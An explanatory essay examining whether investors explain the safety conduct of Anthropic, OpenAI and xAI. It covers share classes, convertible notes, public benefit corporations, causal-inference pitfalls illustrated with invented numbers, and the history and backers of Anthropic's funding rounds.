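# Do investors explain how AI labs behave on safety? Funding at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

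## Who pays for frontier AI, and what the money can buy

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Chips, electricity and staff cost far more than a new company can earn, so the labs have relied on outside funding to grow. Three American labs have quite different funding histories: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX.

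Anthropic is the lab best known for a safety mission, and people worried about advanced AI supplied much of its early money. It raised $124 million in 2021 and then $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who at the time ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of research on AI risk, also took part. If Anthropic now behaves more cautiously than a rival, it is hard to tell from outside why. Its founders may be cautious people who would have acted the same way on anyone's money. The funders may have held the company to its promises. Or founders and funders may have come from the same small circle, so that shared beliefs explain both the money and the conduct.

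In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange and raised about $91.6 billion from its public share sale, more than 700 times the 2021 round (Anthropic, 2026). People who buy shares on an exchange need not have any view about AI risk. Another way to look for investors' influence is therefore to check whether a lab's conduct changes along with its investor base (everyone who has supplied the lab with capital at a given date, with the rights each holds). This test is weak by itself, because a company that grows so fast also changes in many other ways.

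### Safety conduct

Safety conduct is what a developer does to limit harm from its models. Its account of its own mission does not count. An outsider can check several kinds of conduct:

- A lab tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, and publishes the results. Anyone can compare the date of the report with the date of release.
- It delays a release, or restricts who may use the model, because of what the tests turned up.
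- It keeps a written commitment by the deadline it set for itself.
- It supports a bill that would bind it, which leaves a trail of letters and lobbying disclosures.

Investors' influence on safety is easiest to judge when the safer choice costs money. A report that nobody minds is poor evidence about that influence, because it gives investors nothing to object to. A lab that publishes little is also hard to assess, because it may still be testing in private.

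### Forms of money and the rights attached

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Voting is therefore the most direct way for investors to influence how a company behaves, but much of the money in AI came without voting rights.

Donors get no ownership stake in the company, so they have no claim on profits and no shares to sell. They can attach conditions to their gifts, bargain for a board seat or decline to give again. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations.

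The size of an investor's stake is a bad guide to its power over a company. Ordinary shares, which American filings call common stock, make the holder a part-owner, usually with one vote per share, but companies can also create classes of stock with more votes or none. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a non-voting class held mainly by its business partners. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class with ten votes per share and estimates that Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the voting power after the listing. The gap between ownership and power is wider still at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the equity in October 2025, but it alone appoints every director of the company.

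Venture investors more often buy preferred shares. Holders of these shares get paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes down, and they can usually swap into ordinary shares when that is worth more. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists Anthropic preferred stock with the right to recover the purchase price once and to swap each share for one ordinary share. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company on those terms, and there are no other preferred holders. If the company later sells for $500 million, the investor recovers $100 million, twice the $50 million that a tenth of the sale price would bring. If it sells for $5 billion, the investor swaps and collects $500 million. The two choices pay the same at a sale price of $1 billion. Below that price, the preference reduces the investor's loss, while the gain from a huge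 success has no limit.

Purchase contracts for preferred shares often give investors further rights. These may include a board seat, a non-voting board observer, regular financial accounts, or a veto over a sale of the company and over new shares that would rank ahead of the investor's own. Most of these rights lapse when the company goes public and its preferred shares convert to ordinary ones, so investors usually have the most bargaining power while the company is still private and needs another funding round.

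A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares, often at a price fixed in advance. Until then the lender is a creditor and has no shareholder's vote. Amazon lent Anthropic money this way in 2023 and 2024, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. The public paid $83 a share, so each dollar lent at the lower price had become roughly $40 of stock. Amazon has so far converted only part of the notes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports prospectus figures showing that full conversion would raise Amazon's holding from 14.6 to 23.6 percent. Even then, the shares would carry no vote while Amazon held them.

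A cloud company can invest in a lab by supplying computing time, or by paying cash that the lab then spends on renting the company's machines. Under a 2019 partnership, Microsoft gave OpenAI costly cloud capacity and received extensive rights over OpenAI's work, according to Fortune (2025). The partnership also restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital until a new agreement lifted the restriction in October 2025. That restriction worked much like a veto, though it wasn't visible in Microsoft's shares or board seats.

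Some investors promise a large sum and pay it in stages. Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon had pledged $50 billion to OpenAI a few weeks earlier, $35 billion of which depended on a stock market listing or a technological milestone. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank had already made $22.5 billion for OpenAI conditional on a change in OpenAI's legal structure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Holding back money gives an investor leverage even without voting rights. A funder could make payment depend on a safety test, but the known conditions for Amazon and SoftBank concern a listing, a technological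 milestone and a legal structure.

Lenders want repayment with interest and own no share of the lab. They can influence it through covenants, which are promises in the loan contract such as a cap on further borrowing, and through the right to demand the money back if the lab breaks them. In March 2026 OpenAI had a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks and had drawn none of it (OpenAI, 2026). xAI relied more on debt and owed billions of dollars by the time SpaceX took it over, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes. Sometimes an investor borrows the money it puts into a lab, which leaves it less able to wait for a return. SoftBank paid its latest $30 billion to OpenAI in three instalments and raised the last one by selling bonds, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's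 accounts.

### Kinds of funder

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them concluded that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that few people were working to prevent it. Bankman-Fried and Tallinn both had ties to the movement. A mission-minded funder is a donor or investor who gives a lab money at least partly to make AI safer and would accept a lower return for it. This motive is hard to verify, and the same person can want both safety and a profit.

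Venture capital firms invest money that belongs to pension funds, universities and wealthy families, and they have to return it with a gain, typically within about ten years. They are commercial investors, whose stated aim is financial return or business advantage. A commercial investor can also have ties to AI safety. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, lists a fund called Situational Awareness LP among the backers of Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026. The fund exists to make money, but its founder used to work on safety at OpenAI and has written at length about the dangers of superhuman AI.

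The hyperscalers are the largest cloud computing companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They are also strategic investors, meaning companies that own part of a lab and sell to it, buy from it or compete with it. In its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic says they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion on their services over the next decade or so. Anthropic adds that the cloud partnerships let these companies see its prices and commercial terms, information that investors usually have to bargain for. Chip makers such as Nvidia are in a similar position.

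Sovereign funds invest on behalf of a state. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's May round, and two other state investors, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX, joined it. Temasek and MGX had both invested in OpenAI two months earlier. A government may want more than a return, such as data centers on its soil or early access to the technology, but an ordinary shareholding doesn't entitle it to either.

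Founders and employees mostly contribute work and take shares as part of their pay. Founders can also keep control long after others own most of the company. At Anthropic, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Employees rarely have much voting power, but they can leave, so a lab that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has to consider their views on safety as well as on the share price.

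Public shareholders are the newest group. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June 2026, Anthropic followed in November, and OpenAI is preparing to list in 2027. OpenAI had already raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks in March. Most of these shareholders own too little to bargain with management, but they can sell. A falling share price hurts every employee who is paid in stock and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by selling new shares.

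The OpenAI Foundation fits none of these groups, as it is a charity with a mission to protect. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If OpenAI gives up revenue for safety, the Foundation has less money to give away.

### The public benefit corporation

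Directors of an ordinary American company are expected to serve its shareholders' interests. A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company that sells shares and pays taxes, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. According to Anthropic's S-1, its directors are to weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific purpose in its charter, which is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

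In practice, the form mainly protects directors who hold back a profitable model, because they can point to the charter when a shareholder complains. It does much less to make reluctant directors hold one back, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest they must balance. Experts quoted in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can bring a private lawsuit over this balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public whom the mission is meant to protect have no such right, so this part of the mission's legal protection depends on investors.

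Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and said it might lead some investors to discount the stock. The discount is plausible, but the comparison is hard to accept because OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, and the foundation picks its entire board.

xAI's record is a warning against reading much into the form at all. It started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report on its impact, according to The Decoder. The company delivered no such reports and then dropped the status, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts, and a year later Musk's lawyer was still describing it as a public benefit corporation.

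### The three labs in late 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | 2021 | 2015 | 2023 |
| First funders | Individuals worried about AI risk, among them Tallinn and Bankman-Fried | Donors, among them Musk | Musk and private investors |
| Main funders in late 2026 | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), investment and sovereign funds, public shareholders | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025), SoftBank (about 13%), Amazon, Nvidia, venture and sovereign funds | SpaceX, and through it Musk and public shareholders |
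| Legal form | Public benefit corporation, listed | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control, unlisted | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation |

OpenAI's column may already be out of date. Investors reportedly sent the company another $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The investors' names are not public.

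All three labs had early backers who feared AI, so this alone cannot explain what sets Anthropic's conduct apart. Musk was publicly warning about the dangers of AI before he helped fund OpenAI, and he later started xAI.

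## Confounder, link or consequence: the roles funding can play

A lab with a safety mission may also have patient money, meaning money from funders who will wait for a return or accept a smaller one. Comparing labs with similar funding can show whether the mission or the money shapes a lab's conduct, but it can also give the wrong answer, depending on how the labs got their money.

### What would make funding a confounder

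Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine researchers who repeatedly find that people with more bookshelves have healthier gums. The pattern arises because wealthier and more educated people tend to own more books and visit the dentist regularly. Giving someone a bookshelf would not make their gums healthier. Wealth and education are confounders, factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distort the apparent link between them.

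Funding confounds the link between mission and conduct if it influenced whether the lab adopted a safety mission and also influenced conduct by some route other than the mission. Suppose a donor will fund a new lab only if its charter mentions safety, and also doesn't mind late releases. Labs with such charters would then release their models more carefully even if nobody read the charter.

Funding must meet both conditions to be a confounder. If the donor insisted on the charter but affected conduct only through the mission, a plain comparison of labs with and without missions would be sound. VanderWeele (2019) warns in *Principles of confounder selection* that adjusting for a variable like this can increase the bias from an unmeasured confounder. If patient money improves conduct but is equally common among labs with and without a mission, it raises both groups' averages by the same amount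 and doesn't change the gap between them.

Funding is instead a mediator, or link, if the mission came first and attracted the money, which then shaped conduct. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (Adlakha and Kuo, 2023) illustrates this with a fire that makes smoke, which sets off an alarm. If a fume hood keeps the room clear of smoke, or a fog machine fills it, the alarm no longer depends on whether there is a fire. It would be wrong to conclude from this that fires don't set off alarms. A researcher who looks only at labs with the same funding makes a similar mistake if the mission works by bringing in patient funders.

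Funding can also be correlated with a lab's conduct without affecting it. Children with bigger shoes read better because they are older, as Adlakha and Kuo point out, so giving a child bigger shoes won't improve their reading. Similarly, the founders' beliefs may have led them to write a safety mission, approach like-minded donors and test their models carefully, while the donors changed nothing. In that case, replacing the donors with a bank would not change the lab's conduct.

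A mixture of these cases is quite plausible. The founders' beliefs may have brought in the money, and the money may then have affected conduct. If the beliefs otherwise affected conduct only through the mission, comparing labs with similar funding isolates the mission's effect, even though the funders did not help write it. VanderWeele uses a causal diagram of this shape to show that a variable can be worth adjusting for even if it is not a common cause of anything.

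Finally, funding may be a consequence of how a lab behaves. An investor who worries about lawsuits may buy into a lab because it tests thoroughly, while another may prefer a lab with a record of releasing quickly. In both cases the conduct came before the investment, so the investment can't explain it.

Researchers have measured this kind of pairing in venture capital, where companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public, either because those investors help them or because those investors get to pick better companies. *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) found both effects, with the pairing accounting for almost twice as much of the difference as the investors' influence. Sørensen separated the two by using the characteristics of the other investors and companies in the market, which affect who ends up with whom. Three AI labs provide far too few pairings for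 this method, and going public isn't a measure of safety. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that investors caused the differences between companies.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone could score many labs on their safety conduct. Every lab starts with 40 points, a safety mission adds 10, and having patient investors adds 15. Patient investors fund 80 percent of the labs with a safety mission and 20 percent of the others.

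| | With patient money | Without patient money | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety mission | 65 | 50 | 62 |
| No safety mission | 55 | 40 | 43 |

The averages differ by 19 points. If the money came first and encouraged some labs to adopt a mission, funding is a confounder. The mission's effect is then only 10 points, which is the difference between labs with and without a mission that have the same funding (65 against 55, or 50 against 40). The other 9 points come from the money.

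Now suppose the table is the same, but the mission came first and attracted patient funders. Giving a lab a mission would then raise its expected score by the full 19 points, 10 directly and 9 through funding. A researcher who adjusts for funding would still get 10, wrongly leaving out the other 9.

The arithmetic behind the gap is:

gap = direct effect of mission + effect of money × difference in the share of labs with patient money

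19 = 10 + 15 × (0.8 − 0.2)

This is a simple case of the omitted-variable formula, which the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives in full. When a researcher leaves a variable out of a comparison between two groups, the result shifts by that variable's effect times the difference in its average between the groups. If the analysis already includes other variables, the formula uses the difference that remains after adjusting for them. The formula is algebraic, so it holds regardless of which variables cause which. The 9 points can therefore be a bias or a real indirect effect, and VanderWeele notes that researchers cannot in general tell which from statistical analysis alone.

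The formula can also be used to work out how large a confounder would have to be. For funding to explain the entire 19-point gap, patient money would have to add about 32 points (19 divided by 0.6), roughly double the figure in the example. In an intermediate case, where 60 percent of the mission labs would have found patient money even without a mission, the mission accounts for only 20 percentage points of the difference in funding. Its total effect is then 10 + 15 × 0.2, or 13 points.

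Adlakha and Kuo simulated ten million cases to show that the right variables to adjust for depend on the exact causal question. In their data, X raised Y by 0.35 directly and by another 0.13 through Z, for a total effect of 0.48. Holding Z fixed gave only 0.35 because it left out the indirect effect. But to estimate the effect of Z on Y in the same data, they had to hold X fixed. Otherwise the estimate was 0.72 instead of the true 0.65. Neither adjusting for every variable nor adjusting for none is therefore a good general rule.

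If money is only a marker, cautious founders account for the 15 points. With such founders at 80 percent of mission labs and 20 percent of others, and funding that matches founders' caution in 90 percent of cases, the gap between labs with the same funding would be about 14 points. That is closer than 19 to the mission's true effect of 10, but still well above it. VanderWeele concludes more generally that adjusting for a proxy of an unmeasured cause usually reduces the bias, but not always, and rarely removes it completely.

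Adjusting for funding distorts the comparison between mission labs and others if funding is a consequence of conduct. In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of mission labs and 30 percent of others behave well, and patient investors then back 90 percent of the well-behaved labs and 10 percent of the rest. The true difference is 30 percentage points. It shrinks to about 14 points among labs with patient investors, because those investors have screened out most of the badly behaved labs, and to about 10 points among labs without them.

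In real labs, patient money may do nothing where there is no mission and a great deal where managers already want to delay a release, in which case no single number describes its effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are also too few for a regression, but we can establish the order of events at each company.

### Why the dates matter

A cause has to come before its effect, so the investors who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 cannot have caused the company to adopt a safety mission years earlier. They can still affect what it does next. VanderWeele describes a similar problem with body weight, exercise and heart disease. Weight could be a confounder, because heavy people may exercise less, but weight could also be a mediator, because exercise lowers it. If a study measures weight and exercise on the same day, researchers can't tell which role weight is playing. VanderWeele proposes using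 weight from an earlier round of measurements.

"Funding" needs the same treatment, because a lab raises different kinds of money at different times:

- Money that arrived before the founders settled the mission could have shaped it, so it can be a confounder.
- Money that a lab raised on the strength of its mission can be a mediator, or a marker of what the founders believed anyway. Anthropic's early backers may belong here, though a company's first funding and its mission often take shape together.
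- Money that arrived after commercial success, such as Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, may mostly reflect growth in sales. It cannot confound the original link between mission and conduct, but it can change conduct from then on.

Anthropic's total funding consists mostly of huge recent sums, but only the small early ones could have influenced its founding.

Funders can affect a lab before they give it any money, which makes the dates harder to interpret. Founders may write a safety mission because they expect donors to like it, and managers may drop an awkward promise months before they ask for money. Bashir and colleagues also stress that a cause must come before its effect, but that this order doesn't rule out confounding. A lab may weaken a policy after a funding round because a competitor has just released a better model. So it helps to know how the lab behaved long before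 the round, and whether a rival that raised no money at the time changed in the same way.

### The labs missing from the comparison

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all raised enormous sums, and a lab that failed to do so would not be at the frontier and so would not be in the comparison. Looking only at the cases that lasted creates survivorship bias. In *Collider scope* (2017), Munafò, Tilling and colleagues argue that selection can distort the relationships between variables as well as their averages. They note that researchers readily accept that a selected sample gives misleading averages but often assume that the relationships are unaffected.

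Adlakha and Kuo give the example of a college that awards scholarships for good grades or athletic talent. Even if grades and talent are unrelated among applicants, they will be negatively related among scholarship holders, because a holder with poor grades must have athletic talent. Something similar could happen with AI labs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of new labs attract safety-minded donors and half have ruthless commercial managers, that the two are unrelated, and that a lab needs at least one of them to reach the frontier. Half of the frontier labs with such donors will then have ruthless managers, compared with all of those without. An observer of these invented labs would wrongly conclude that donors restrain managers.

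The bias can also make a mission's effect look smaller than it is. *Reducing bias in experimental ecology through directed acyclic graphs* discusses an experiment with seedlings of 12 Chilean rainforest species, some grown in bright light and some in dim light. More seedlings died in dim light, and slow growers are generally more likely to die, so the dim-light plants that survived to the final measurement were probably the faster growers. If a safety mission makes it harder to raise money, and being cautious makes it harder still, the mission labs that survive will be the least cautious ones. Comparing them with other surviving labs would understate the mission's effect.

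Following one lab over time avoids part of this problem, because it compares the lab with itself. But it leaves out labs that nobody funded, which may be the best evidence of what investors refuse to pay for.

### How much power do investors have?

Funding can act as a confounder or a mediator only if investors can affect a lab's conduct. A participant in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains AI safety researchers, questioned investors' influence in the 2024 forum post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*. Most frontier labs acknowledge extreme risks yet race to build AI as capable as humans, and a common explanation is that investors force executives to put profit first. The writer grants that markets favor profit-seeking companies in the long run, since other companies go bankrupt more often or never find investors. But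 these pressures work only on average, and in the short run investors often fail to stop a company from ruining itself, as happened at FTX. The writer therefore thinks it unclear how much investors control a lab's strategy, let alone a decision about training one dangerous model, and expects their power to vary by company, type of decision and timescale.

If investors have little power over AI labs, warning investors about AI risk would do little to change the labs. Laws that work by changing the labs' financial incentives might also have little effect. Investors who own shares across the whole economy have a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt their other holdings, but this matters only if the labs' managers have to listen to them.

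Parts of this argument are out of date, because stock market filings now set out who votes on what at Anthropic and SpaceX, making formal power much clearer than it was in 2024. These filings support the claim that power varies by company. It also varies by decision. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) describes a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors fire the guardians of its mission. Such a drastic power is of little use in a dispute over a single release.

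FTX is also a poor example because its managers hid what they were doing, whereas everyone can see a lab release a model. Labs also need new money more often than "long periods" suggests. Anthropic took large sums from investors in April, May and November 2026, and they could have refused each time. A failed funding round can change a company's plans within weeks, while going bankrupt takes years.

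Investors' informal power remains hard to judge. One reader replied to the post that Microsoft seemed to have no formal control over OpenAI during its 2023 leadership crisis, but could credibly threaten to hire away its staff. The reader added that how a lab treats its current investors sends a signal to future ones. The post's writer suspected that labs might have almost entirely freed themselves from investors' influence.

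Other critics of the labs think it is already clear that only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier. They reason that a safety-minded lab has to work with the most advanced models to understand them and to attract good researchers. The computing power for this costs so much that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for it. Such funders won't spend billions on a lab that might shelve a finished model out of altruism, since they can back a less scrupulous rival or build models themselves. The critics conclude that the lab must behave like any other profit-maximizer, whatever its founders believe, and that its safety policies will last only as long as they barely reduce its profits.

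The premise about cost is hard to dispute, and so is the one about rivals, since Amazon has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. The weakest step in the argument is from needing commercial money to maximizing profit. Economists have long debated a general version of this step, which Milton Friedman made famous in 1953. In his version, companies that don't maximize profit will fail to find funding or go bankrupt, so the survivors must all be maximizers. Dutta and Radner (1999) tested this with a mathematical model in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and got nearly the opposite result.

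In their model, a company can attract funding if it offers investors the going rate of return, even if it could earn more. For example, if a hypothetical lab could return 30 percent a year and investors would settle for 15, its managers could spend some of the difference on things investors don't care about, such as delaying a release. This slack disappears if the going rate is as high as the best return any company could offer. The paper gains of Anthropic's early lenders suggest a lot of slack in hindsight, though nobody could have counted on it in 2023.

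Dutta and Radner also show that a company that strictly maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually. It pays out any capital above a certain level, because its owners value the cash more than further growth, and sooner or later a run of losses wipes out the rest. A company that keeps more capital in reserve has some chance of lasting forever.

I doubt this second result applies much to AI labs, which need to survive the next few years, not indefinitely. The model also assumes that each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, while a lab may believe that returns come from being the biggest.

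Not maximizing profit is in any case a different thing from being careful. In Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*

In one economic model, a spiteful company with market power may outlast its profit-maximizing competitors by giving up some of its own profit to hurt theirs even more. An AI lab that sells below cost to deprive its rivals of revenue would fit that description, but this would not make it cautious. Other economic models find that markets favor profit-maximizers. Together, these models allow for a safety-minded lab at the frontier but don't guarantee that one will last.

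The critics are more plausible when they predict that labs will be careful wherever care is profitable. Customers want reliable products, so a lot of safety work is also good business. A lab that repeatedly gave up large revenues for safety and still raised money on good terms would be evidence against their view. Even if they are right, this could happen without investors demanding anything, because labs that give up revenue for safety fail to get funding.

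### What each explanation predicts

A record without open disputes proves little, because it could mean that investors and managers agreed, that the investors didn't care, or that everyone understood an unspoken threat. The most useful evidence comes from times when the two sides wanted different things, or when one group of investors replaced another.

- Under selection, investors and labs pair up because they already agree. The founders' views and the lab's careful habits should be older than the money, and the investors should have a record of similar views from before they invested. Conduct should stay much the same after a like-minded investor sells.
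- Under enforcement, investors make a lab keep to its mission. There should be a right, a condition or a credible threat, and the lab should do something costly that its managers would otherwise have avoided. Letters, lawsuits or board minutes may record the quarrel. Conduct should slip once the investors lose their leverage, for example when their special rights lapse at a stock market listing.
- Under erosion, a lab weakens its mission or its conduct to satisfy investors or attract new ones. The changes should cluster around funding rounds, including the months before them, and should affect the safety measures that cost the most. Contracts or internal messages may mention what investors wanted. If rivals that weren't raising money made the same changes at the same time, competition is the likelier cause.
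- Under indifference, investors neither help nor hurt. They should keep paying, at rising valuations, after good and bad safety news alike, and leave whatever rights they have over safety unused. Conduct should follow the wishes of whoever runs the lab, and a change of investors should make no difference to it.

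## Selection: who chose whom in Anthropic's funding rounds

Private companies label their main funding rounds with letters, starting with Series A. Anthropic announced its Series A on May 28, 2021 and its Series H on May 28, 2026. The Series H investors had little in common with the Series A investors.

### The rounds

Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million Series A. Anthropic (2021) also named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research, and James McClave as investors. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) connects McClave with a company called Infotech.

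Anthropic raised its $580 million Series B in April 2022, when it had around 40 employees and no product on sale. The investors it named included Sam Bankman-Fried and two of his colleagues: Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. The other named investors, Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had already invested in the Series A.

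Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Commercial and strategic investors have led every large round since.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Kind of investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Mostly people worried about AI risk |
| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX, its executives and earlier backers |
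| Google | Early 2023 | $300 million | Google | Strategic |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | Venture capital and technology companies |
| Amazon | 2023–2024 | $8 billion | Amazon | Strategic |
| Series D | 2024 | About $750 million | Menlo Ventures | Venture capital |
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | Venture capital |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | Investment and sovereign funds |
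| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Coatue | Investment and sovereign funds |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Investment funds, sovereign funds, hyperscalers |

The table leaves out some later deals with strategic investors, including commitments of $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The Series H figure includes $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, so the round brought in about $50 billion of new commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

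### How much came from mission-minded funders

Anthropic has not published what each person paid in the Series A, so outsiders can only calculate an upper limit on mission-minded funding. The first two rounds raised $704 million. Attributing all of it to mission-minded funders is generous, since Schmidt and McClave may have had ordinary reasons to invest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts the total raised before the public share sale at $141 billion. Mission-minded funders therefore supplied at most 0.5 percent of that total.

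Other counts of the total are lower but barely change the share. Forge Global lists $118.15 billion and the data company PitchBook (2026) gives $126.8 billion, and the share is about 0.6 percent with either figure. A few mission-minded investors may have joined later rounds unnoticed, but they would have needed to invest about another $700 million to bring the share up to 1 percent.

The share was far higher when the company was young. startups.one.gob.es' *Anthropic*, an entry in a Spanish government directory of startups, lists the amounts of the early rounds, which give the following ceilings:

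| Point in time | Total raised or pledged | Ceiling on mission-minded share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After Series B | $0.70 billion | 100% |
| After Google's first investment | $1.00 billion | 70% |
| After Series C | $1.45 billion | 48% |
| After Amazon's and Google's pledges of late 2023 | $7.55 billion | 9% |
| Before the public share sale of 2026 | $141 billion | 0.5% |

Amazon and Google paid their 2023 pledges in stages, so mission-minded funders' share of the cash received fell more slowly than the fourth row suggests. Even so, these funders went from supplying all of Anthropic's money to less than a tenth of it in well under a year.

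Early money also bought much more of the company per dollar. The Spanish directory lists a valuation of $845 million for the Series A. If that figure includes the new money, $124 million bought about 15 percent of Anthropic. At the Series H valuation of $965 billion, the same sum would have bought about 0.013 percent. The early backers' share of the company is therefore much larger than their share of the money invested, though each later round diluted it.

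Most of the mission-minded money came from FTX and its executives. PYMNTS's *It's Not Just FTX* reports that FTX's venture arm invested $500 million, Bankman-Fried another $80 million and Ellison $10 million. The total of $590 million is more than the entire round, so either one of the figures is wrong or they overlap. In either case, FTX and its executives supplied between 70 and 85 percent of the $704 million.

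Whether FTX's part belongs in the count is debatable. US prosecutors alleged that the $500 million came from customers' deposits, as Forkast reported during Bankman-Fried's trial. If so, many of the people who paid for Anthropic's early research were cryptocurrency traders who had never heard of it. But Bankman-Fried chose the investment, so his motive is what matters for selection. Leaving out FTX's $500 million would cut the ceiling to 0.14 percent.

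### Why the early backers invested

Tallinn has explained his reasons more fully than the others. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he says he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. His concern dates from March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who was already warning that AI could destroy humanity. Through Yudkowsky's institute he met Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive.

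Tallinn had also considered backing OpenAI. He offered to pay for its safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but he gave it nothing. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately, though he was unsure about investing. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but he also described a new lab as "proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the field.

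He has since described his general policy as investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He doesn't quite fit the usual picture of a donor who sacrifices profit for a cause, because the more Anthropic is worth, the more he can give away. An investor with this policy has some reason to want the company to grow quickly, even if he cares only about safety.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz said he was investing in AI by 2012, when he dismissed talk of its dangers as science fiction. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in 2019, he still thought such systems would never get very far. He made predictions based on that view, then checked them later and found he had been wrong. By October 2025 he was a board observer at Anthropic. He was still uneasy that a lab making its models more capable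 may also be making them more dangerous, and said he did not "feel super resolved" about it.

Moskovitz's personal ties may explain his investment as well as his beliefs do. He, his wife Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy, which Fortune (2025) describes as one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. By one account, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

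Bankman-Fried left a less reliable record. According to Fortune, he funded several efforts to reduce the danger from AI, so investing in Anthropic fitted his giving. But Anthropic was also a promising startup, and he invested in many of those. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, is an easier case. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists its aims as preventing catastrophic conflict, keeping powerful AI away from malevolent people and improving the welfare of AI systems. A nonprofit with those aims had little reason to buy shares in an AI lab unless it thought the lab, or the profits, would further them.

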